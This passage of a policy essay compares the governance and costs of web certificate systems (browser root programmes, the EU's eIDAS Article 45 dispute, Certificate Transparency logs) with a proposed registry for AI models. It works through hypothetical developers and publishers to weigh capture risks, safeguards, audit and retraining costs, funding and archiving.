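In practice a CA needs approval from the browser programmes of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, as Rescorla notes in Educated Guesswork. All four organisations are American, and no government appoints the people who run the programmes. European politicians and certificate sellers objected to this, and the EU tried to limit the programmes' power when it revised eIDAS, its law on electronic identity.

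The dispute concerned *qualified certificates*, which name the person or company behind a website. National authorities in the EU approve and supervise the companies that issue them. Article 45 of the revised law requires browsers to recognise these certificates and forbids subjecting them to mandatory requirements beyond those in the law. Supporters of the article argued that browser makers set the rules for their own competitors and that nobody could appeal against the browser makers' decisions.

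By 8 November 2023, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against the article, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). They warned that a mistake or deliberate abuse by one member state would affect citizens in all the others. For example, a state that controlled an approved issuer might use a false certificate to read people's messages. Google objected in *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) that the article would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements.

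Both sides had something to gain. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a Mozilla campaign site, said that the provision's champion was a trade group whose members sell qualified certificates. It also said the group had claimed that browsers would need a European standards body's permission to apply checks such as Certificate Transparency. Google and Mozilla were defending their own authority. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) records that some of the law's defenders dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation.

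The European Union adopted a compromise in 2024. Under Article 45a, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach or a certificate's integrity may take precautions first. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor and the issuer in writing. The supervisor investigates, and if it decides the certificate should keep its status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. The law's preamble says browser makers remain free to protect web security as they think best, but a preamble can't override the articles.

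A browser might have to keep recognising a European issuer with a record of late revocations and broken promises like Entrust's, because these may not count as a security breach or a loss of integrity. Official supervision doesn't guarantee that an issuer is secure either, since DigiNotar was an approved issuer of qualified certificates when the intruder broke in.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (European Commission, 2025) sets the technical standards, which apply from 6 January 2027. It allows an issuer to bind a qualified certificate to another certificate. A browser could then use an ordinary, logged certificate to secure the connection and the qualified one only to display the owner's name, which would remove much of the danger. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, objected more to who controls the checks than to logging itself. It wanted to free qualified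 issuers from browsers' approval programmes but suggested logging their certificates once Europe has its own logs.

### Where an AI registry would be vulnerable

Developers already help write the rules for signing models. Staff of Google and NVIDIA, which both publish models, worked on OpenSSF's signing standard. They had the expertise and the need, and nothing suggests bad faith. But the standard lets a publisher sign without using a log, so someone who signs with a stolen key can go unnoticed. A publisher such as Marlowe Press, which would want to know about training data, has had no comparable role. Standards bodies are open to anyone who can spare an engineer for two years, which favours large companies even if nobody intends it.

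Large firms may also support strict rules because small ones can't meet them. If every entry needed a yearly outside audit, Tarnfield could easily afford one, while Pallister might have to stop releasing models. New York's law avoids this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less, but an exemption works only as long as buyers don't demand registration from everyone. Even requirements set in good faith can reduce the number of participants. Browser makers' uptime standards, for example, had kept the number of Certificate Transparency log operators down to six.

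Hugging Face would be the obvious choice to run a registry, because it already hosts the models. But it could delay a competitor's entry in the registry, give an abandoned name to someone else, or change its terms suddenly. Its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Few developers who disliked its decisions would leave, because their users look for models there.

A state registry is open to political pressure. Much of the assessment China requires before filing concerns political content. In the United States, the duty to report large computing clusters disappeared with a change of president. The Senate bill S. 5061 would let NIST write the rules for removing a model from its registry, and a future administration could use those rules against a company it disliked or decline to apply them to one it favored.

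The regulator may also come to depend on the companies it registers. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in 2026, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that have to file. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements with those companies. A regulator or evaluator who will need a company's cooperation later has a reason to be lenient now. Symantec's partner restricted what the auditors it paid could sample, and they left the restriction out of their report.

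### Five safeguards and what each one misses

*Several operators* prevent any one organisation from blocking entries, provided that developers use more than one. A registry should not count a developer's own log, or one belonging to a close commercial partner, towards the required number. Otherwise it could repeat DigiCert's arrangement, where one of the two operators is the company under scrutiny. Finding enough operators is harder. DeBlasio (2026) concedes in *Welcome to mtcs@* that there are few incentives to run a certificate log. Chrome will therefore expect CAs in its planned successor system, at least at first, to keep copies of one another's logs. This provides capacity, but it means CAs will be checking their colleagues and competitors.

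*Open submission* stops an operator from picking its customers. Treitz and Künnemann point out that anyone can submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log. But if anyone can enter a model in a registry, squatters can too, so the registry has to check identities, and whoever makes those checks can turn people away. Even after a model is listed, a cloud catalogue could ignore its entry because of the country it came from.

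*Published criteria* let an applicant see why it failed and compare its treatment with that of other applicants. Google publishes its requirements for logs, and Acer describes what happens when a log breaks them. Engineers aim to respond within a day, discuss the incident on a public mailing list and estimate the effect on websites before retiring a log. Google also asks for comments on some changes. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explained why Chrome had required every certificate to appear in at least one log of the older design and invited objections to dropping the requirement.

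None of this binds Google, which reserves the right in its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Such discretion has some justification. Each of Entrust's failures was small, and a CA that could insist on the letter of the rules might be impossible to remove. But an organization's promise to follow its own criteria is worth much more when somebody else can enforce it.

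The list of accepted logs isn't in a log. Google already sends most unauthorised apps a different list from the one Chrome uses, though it announced this openly and had good reasons. A captured registry could do the same secretly, giving customers one list of approved signers and regulators another. An AI registry could prevent that by entering its own rules, lists and decisions in the log.

*Independent witnesses* make it hard to show different lists to different people, but they see only hashes. They would sign the checkpoints of a registry that had refused all of Hesterby's submissions, because the list could still grow correctly without those entries. It also matters who chooses the witnesses, and in the planned system Chrome would decide whose signatures count. Under one option the team was weighing, according to slides on Transparency.dev, Chrome would be the only outside signer. In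 April 2026 DeBlasio described a plan to require a signature from a second organisation besides the CA, but nothing was final.

*The right to copy the whole log and leave* is the strongest of the five against an operator that tries to hide or destroy evidence. Anyone with a full copy and a signed checkpoint can prove what the log contained, even after the operator has shut down. The right is of little use if the operator serves the data too slowly to copy. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, a member of Chrome's team gave the unofficial view that tight limits on reading a log conflict with the purpose of transparency. Under McKernon and colleagues' confidential plan, outsiders could copy only hashes.

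A copy of a registry, even a perfect one, has no authority until the people who rely on the original accept it. If browser makers accept only the logs on their own lists, a CA can't use promises from any other log, even one with identical contents. Anyone could copy AFRINIC's list of who holds which IP addresses, but the copy would be useless until networks agreed to follow it. Developers who left a captured AI registry could take all the evidence with them, but the customers' software, procurement contracts and fines that made the entries matter would still be tied to the old registry. The threat to leave is credible only if the law or the software already accepts proofs from several logs, so that developers can move without the old operator's permission.

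### One strong enforcer or several?

Experience on the web supports having a strong enforcer. Chrome required certificates to be logged without waiting for the other browsers, whereas Mozilla hesitated to move first against Symantec. Several equally powerful enforcers might all have waited for one another.

The case for dispersed control depends on which power is dispersed. Today each of four browser programmes can refuse a CA. Suppose that each wrongly accepts 20% of careless CAs and that they judge independently. Only 0.16% of careless CAs would then be accepted by all four (0.2⁴). But if each programme also wrongly refused 2% of honest CAs, about 8% of honest CAs would be refused by at least one (1 − 0.98⁴). The programmes share information, so the real figures would be closer to the single-programme rates of 20% and 2%.

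Article 45 lets each of the 27 EU member states approve certificate issuers that browsers across the EU must recognise. If each state had an independent 1% chance of approving a bad issuer, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 24% (1 − 0.99²⁷). DigiNotar was so damaging because of the same weakness, which is that one failure can affect everyone. An AI registry would share this weakness if any of several governments could admit a model on behalf of all the others.

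But wrongful refusal does more harm in AI than on the web. When Chrome dropped Entrust, a website could buy a certificate from another CA the same day. If the main enforcer refuses Kestrel-8, Hesterby can't get a substitute for its own model. Hesterby therefore needs a better remedy than Entrust had, but one that doesn't leave customers exposed to a dangerous model during the dispute.

Under Article 45a, the browser maker acts first and another body reviews the decision, which allows both speed and a second opinion. The flaw is that the reviewer is a supervisor from the same state system that approved the issuer. An AI registry could let its enforcer suspend an entry at once for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and require it to log its reasons. Hesterby could then appeal to a panel of members from several countries who had no part in registering or suspending the model. Pallister could try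 to capture the panel too, but it would have to win over two bodies instead of one and overcome written reasons that anyone could already have copied.

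## What does it cost to run and to watch a registry?

Someone would have to pay for the appeal panel, running the log, reading all of it, and checking whether its entries are true. On the web, logs have become cheap to run, but reading all of them has become too expensive for most domain owners. An AI registry would be small enough to make both cheap, but checking whether a single entry is true could cost more than running the log for a century.

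### Running the log

Let's Encrypt paid "approaching seven figures" a year in cloud bills for its older logs, according to Aas. It expected to spend about $4.5 million on all its work in 2025, so the logs may have taken up to a fifth of the budget. Aas blamed the database behind each log, which held 7 to 10 terabytes for every six months of certificates. The database needed large machines with fast disks and a lot of memory, and monitors trying to copy the whole log sometimes overloaded it. A test log had already failed when its database reached a 16-terabyte limit.

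Static CT logs need no such database, because they publish their entries as ordinary files. Every reader receives the same ones, so the operator can compress them, keep them in cheap storage and let intermediate servers hold copies. Geomys runs its log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, data-centre space and bandwidth, according to Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*. The log needs one server with four processor cores and 1 to 3 terabytes of storage. Browser makers require it to be available 99% of the time, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in three months, so one person working office hours can probably look after it.

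The operator must not lose data, though, and ordinary backups don't help. Restoring yesterday's copy would remove certificates that the operator has since promised to publish. An AI registry would have the same problem, because developers would already hold inclusion proofs for the missing entries. The operator therefore has to store each entry on several disks before responding to the submission.

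MerkleMap, which runs a certificate search service, rejects Let's Encrypt's figure in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage on Amazon's cloud costs $27,600 a year. Even with large machines and several copies, it thinks the bill should be no more than $200,000, or $20,000 on rented hardware. It argues that the remaining $800,000 could come only from fees for outgoing data, and that this would be enough to send out the whole dataset hundreds of times. MerkleMap also complains that the announcement did not mention that Amazon's cloud business is a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt.

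The hundreds of copies are more plausible than MerkleMap suggests. Operators of older logs have reported sending out 1 to 2 gigabits a second, or 4 to 8 petabytes a year, which is 200 to 400 times 20 terabytes. Aas did not mention bandwidth, so this is only a possible explanation. MerkleMap is right that the choice of host matters. The drop from almost $1 million to $10,000 reflects more than the new design, because Geomys keeps its own server in a data centre while Let's Encrypt paid cloud prices, and the Geomys log held only 314 gigabytes of compressed data in June 2026.

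MerkleMap also refuses to monitor any log that runs Sunlight, Valsorda's software, because it considers the way Sunlight handles secret keys unsafe. Valsorda did not accept that this was a vulnerability. Either way, MerkleMap would not show its users a false certificate that appeared only in Sunlight logs.

### Reading all of it

Every monitor downloads every entry, so a log sends out far more data than it takes in. In June 2026 the Geomys log was sending 400 to 800 megabits a second, which is about 6.5 terabytes a day at a rate of 600. Valsorda estimates that the Static CT design cuts bandwidth by almost 80%, but making logs easier to read may attract more readers.

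Many logs already hold more than two billion certificates each (Ristić, 2025, *Waiting for Static CT Logs*). Ristić expects the number of certificates to at least double by March 2029, when their maximum lifetime will fall to 47 days.

The designers of Certificate Transparency intended domain owners to download all the logs and pick out their own certificates. *Server Monitoring of Merkle Tree Certificates* (McMillion, 2026) recounts that as the logs grew, this became too expensive for owners and for the logs that had to serve them. Owners turned instead to a few public monitors, which have sometimes missed certificates without alerting anyone.

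Merkle Tree Certificates, the planned successor to the web's current system, would inherit this weakness. *Server Monitoring*, McMillion's slides for an internet standards meeting, points out that a dishonest CA could hide a false certificate from its victim in two ways. The system's safety depends on whichever is easier. The CA could corrupt enough of the outside cosigners that sign its log, but browser makers vet them and their cheating leaves proof. It could instead corrupt the victim's monitor, which nobody vets and which can fail to report a certificate without leaving proof that it cheated.

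### How an owner could read a small part and miss nothing

A *verifiable index* is meant to remove the need to trust the monitor. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* compares it to the index at the back of a book, which lists where each term appears. With a verifiable index, a reader can also check that the list is complete.

Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, worked out an early version. Each time a log adds a batch of certificates, it also builds a small Merkle tree of the domain names in that batch, sorted by their spelling backwards. Suppose a batch covers four names:

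| Position | Domain name | Spelled backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tarnfield.example | elpmaxe.dleifnrat |
| 2 | marlowe.example | elpmaxe.ewolram |
| 3 | shop.marlowe.example | elpmaxe.ewolram.pohs |
| 4 | harrow.example | elpmaxe.worrah |

Reversing the names puts all of Marlowe Press's addresses side by side. A notification service sends Marlowe Press entries 2 and 3, the entries on either side, and inclusion proofs for all four. Because the four entries are consecutive, the service cannot have left out a Marlowe certificate between them. If the batch contained no Marlowe certificates, two neighbouring entries would prove it.

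The log signs the top hash of the small tree along with its checkpoint. Marlowe Press can therefore use any notification service, even one it distrusts, provided that at least one honest party downloads the batch and checks that the log sorted it correctly. The proofs total about 24 Kb a day for each log. Dahlberg and Pulls calculated that one processor core with a 1 gigabit connection could notify 288 million subscribers about one of Google's logs. But log operators would have had to adopt a newer version of the standard, and at the time Dahlberg and Pulls knew of none that had.

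McMillion's draft, from April 2026, covers a CA's whole log with one index and gets its top hash to owners through the log itself:

1. An index operator downloads the CA's log, builds an index by domain name, and sends the CA the index's web address and top hash.
2. The CA adds a special entry to its log that lists several such indexes. When the cosigners sign the state of the log, their signatures also cover these hashes.
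3. Every entry carries a counter of the special entries so far. The owner can use it to find the newest one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes a few dozen lookups in a log of a billion entries.
4. The owner asks one of the listed indexes for its domain. It receives the certificates and a proof, which it checks against the hash in the special entry.

The owner also needs to know that it is looking at the genuine log. Its own certificate contains a top hash of that log, and browsers accept the certificate only if the right cosigners have signed the hash. A dishonest CA would then have to corrupt the cosigners, not just an index.

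The CA decides whether to add special entries, although an owner would notice if the entries stopped. Somebody must still download the entire log and recompute each index, and the draft doesn't assign that job to anyone. The draft was also unfinished, with the format of the special entries still to be written, and was due to expire on 26 October 2026. Transparency.dev calls its own index an experiment that is not on its near-term roadmap.

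### The cost of a false alarm

Even with a complete list of certificates, an owner can't tell from the list alone which are false. Cloudflare emails customers when a new certificate for one of their domains appears in a log, and by 2026 it did this for more than 650,000 domains. Most of the emails were about certificates that Cloudflare had ordered for the customer. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti quote a customer who had switched the alerts off everywhere and "wasn't even actually reading them by the end".

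A certificate can renew about six times a year. If all 650,000 domains did so, Cloudflare would send 3.9 million alerts a year. At 30 seconds each, customers would spend 32,500 hours, the work of about 16 full-time employees, confirming routine renewals that they pay Cloudflare to handle. The same kind of noise led Cloudflare to leave alerts off for some of its own domains before the Fina case.

Suppressing the routine alerts was difficult because the alert system and the ordering system did not share information. The alert system found the preliminary certificate in the log before the ordering system had received the final one. Cloudflare now records a hash of the public key as soon as it generates the key, before the CA receives the order. If a logged certificate contains that key, the alert system sends nothing. Hesterby's release software would likewise need to store a model's hashes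 before submitting the entry, or every genuine release could raise a false alarm.

Log operators can cause false alarms too. In January 2026, Geomys switched off a log whose certificates had all expired, while Chrome still listed the log as usable. In the discussion of *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026), Andrew Ayer warned that monitors would report a possible gap in their records when nothing was missing, and that people would come to ignore such reports. Geomys put the log back online for readers the same day.

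### Estimating the cost of an AI registry

A registry with two million entries, about one for each model on Hugging Face, would take up 4 gigabytes if each entry were 2 kilobytes, and would fit on a phone. Two kilobytes is reasonable for a typical model, since Tarn-4's 48 file hashes alone need 1.5. Adding a 2,420-byte post-quantum signature to each entry would bring the registry to just under 9 gigabytes.

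Existing certificate logs are fast enough for a registry. They receive roughly 300 certificates a second, according to *Introducing TesseraCT*, Transparency.dev's presentation of Google's newer log software. At that rate, a log would record two million model releases in less than two hours. If developers released 3,000 models a day and 1,000 organisations each downloaded the new entries, the log would send out 6 gigabytes a day, or about half a megabit a second. Marlowe Press could keep its own copy and search it without a verifiable index. Two logs with different operators would probably cost less than $20,000 a year, excluding staff.

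How much work it takes to check a claim in a registry entry depends on the claim. Comparing the hashes of downloaded files takes minutes. Automated scans for malicious code also take few enough resources to run on almost everything. Nguyen and colleagues note that one security company's database held the results of 4 million scans of 1.4 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025.

Testing what a model can do costs more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent through eight standard sets of tasks at roughly $800 in fees to the model's provider. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a set of software tasks that cost more than $2,200 to run once with an expensive model. Neither figure includes staff costs. At $800 each, testing two million models would cost $1.6 billion. The results might expose a developer that understated its model's abilities, but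 they would not reveal anything about the model's training data.

An auditor could examine a developer's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies' safety and security. If an audit at the lowest level occupied four specialists for three months, at $200,000 a year each, their pay alone would come to $200,000. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only the highest level is meant to rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Marlowe Press suspects Tarnfield of deception, so it could not yet buy the audit it needs.

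Repeating the training is the most expensive check. The developers of Olmo 3, a language model with 32 billion parameters, published the data and code needed to repeat their work. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the project occupied 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) values those 1.376 million chip-hours at about $2.75 million, or $2 an hour. A clean repeat might be cheaper, since the 56 days included evaluation and time lost to faults.

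| Check | One entry | 100 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of agent tasks | $800 | $80,000 |
| Company audit, with the staff assumed above | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Repeating the training of a model like Olmo 3 | $2.75 million | $275 million |

Tarn-4 is far larger than Olmo 3. Its training used 100,000 chips for 90 days, so a full repeat at $2 per chip-hour would cost $432 million. Repeating ten of its 1,000 training intervals would cost about $4.3 million and have a 1% chance of including the one with Marlowe's books.

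A registry could run hash checks and malware scans on every entry and audit only a few developers, some of them chosen at random. Random audits deter lying only if the penalties are large. If Tarnfield had a 2% chance of an audit that would expose its lie, and the lie saved it $10 million in licence fees, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million for lying to lose money on average. New York's maximum penalty for a first false statement is $1 million.

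### Who pays, and what they look for

Registrants could easily cover the basic costs. If the registry needed $2 million a year for eight staff and its logs, fifty large developers would each pay $40,000. Charging for each entry would be worse, because the operator would earn more by accepting doubtful entries, including those from squatters, than by refusing them. Developers that pay their own auditors can also shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, the registry could collect the money and assign the auditor, so that Tarnfield would pay for its audit without choosing who does it.

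Large technology companies pay for much of Certificate Transparency. Google runs logs and audits, and Geomys runs its log for free, funded by retainers from companies such as Tailscale and Sentry. Sponsors have good reason to look for threats to their own users. A cloud company that offers Kestrel-8 might well pay someone to find the tampered Kestrel-8.1. It would be less eager to search Tarn-4's training data for Marlowe's novels, especially if it made money from selling Tarn-4.

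Governments can pay for checks that no business would profit from, and they can compel answers. But officials look first for what their law targets or their ministers care about, which is largely political content in China and catastrophic risk in New York, so a publisher's complaint could wait a long time in either place.

Insurers might have the strongest motive to find out the truth about training data, if they cover the loss. If Tarnfield's policy covered copyright claims, its insurer would want to know about Marlowe's books before a lawsuit, but it would have no reason to ask if the policy excluded AI. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly and to require their own AI suppliers to have explicit cover. Even a diligent insurer would probably tell Tarnfield, but not Marlowe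 Press, what it found, and it would ignore harms that nobody could claim for.

Volunteers choose what to check, as Ayer did when he found Symantec's test certificates. They can handle 4 gigabytes of entries but not an audit that occupies a team for months. Marlowe Press could pay for its own checks, as domain owners do, or share the cost with other publishers. Either way, it would get the search it wanted, but a novelist who belonged to no association would not.

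### When the money stops

People notice quickly when an operator stops paying for a log, because CAs can no longer submit certificates and monitors raise alarms, but a watcher can stop without anyone noticing. In the January 2026 discussion, Ayer said that nobody had complained when the Geomys log stopped issuing checkpoints. He guessed that no monitor was checking for this any more, because the one he knew of, run by Graham Edgecombe, had closed. Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, said he would probably stop following some of the 2025 logs because he lacked the resources.

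Google had kept copies of many old certificate logs, but Boneff (2026) announced in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* that the company would switch them off within days and make no new ones. Readers could instead use the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library where Valsorda had been depositing old logs. Operators could archive their own logs from then on.

*Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) had proposed the method a few months earlier. Valsorda's tools pack a log into compressed files of about 16 million entries each and add the log's final checkpoint to every file, so that a reader can verify each file on its own. A DigiCert log with 90.8 million entries fitted into 61.2 gigabytes. Valsorda wrote the tools in an afternoon, but then spent three or four days trying to find out why the Internet Archive kept rejecting one of the six files, and never learned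 the cause.

A larger log, Geomys's for the second half of 2025, exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item, so Valsorda offered it as a torrent, which users download from one another. That copy will last only as long as someone keeps sharing it. *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown* (Roos, 2026) gave 13 days' notice that DigiCert would close two logs. By then, a volunteer had already copied one but was struggling to copy the other because DigiCert limited download speeds.

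A 4-gigabyte AI registry would fit within the Internet Archive's limit more than 270 times over, and national libraries could each keep a copy for almost nothing. The evidence behind the entries is much larger. Tarn-4's 18 trillion tokens would take up about 72 terabytes at four bytes each. Keeping them would cost about $100,000 a year at MerkleMap's quoted price for database storage, and ordinary archive storage should be much cheaper. That is very little for a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so a registry could reasonably require Tarnfield to keep the data for as long as a court might ask for it. The registry would also need a plan for Tarnfield's bankruptcy, such as a copy of the data held by an archive and paid for in advance.
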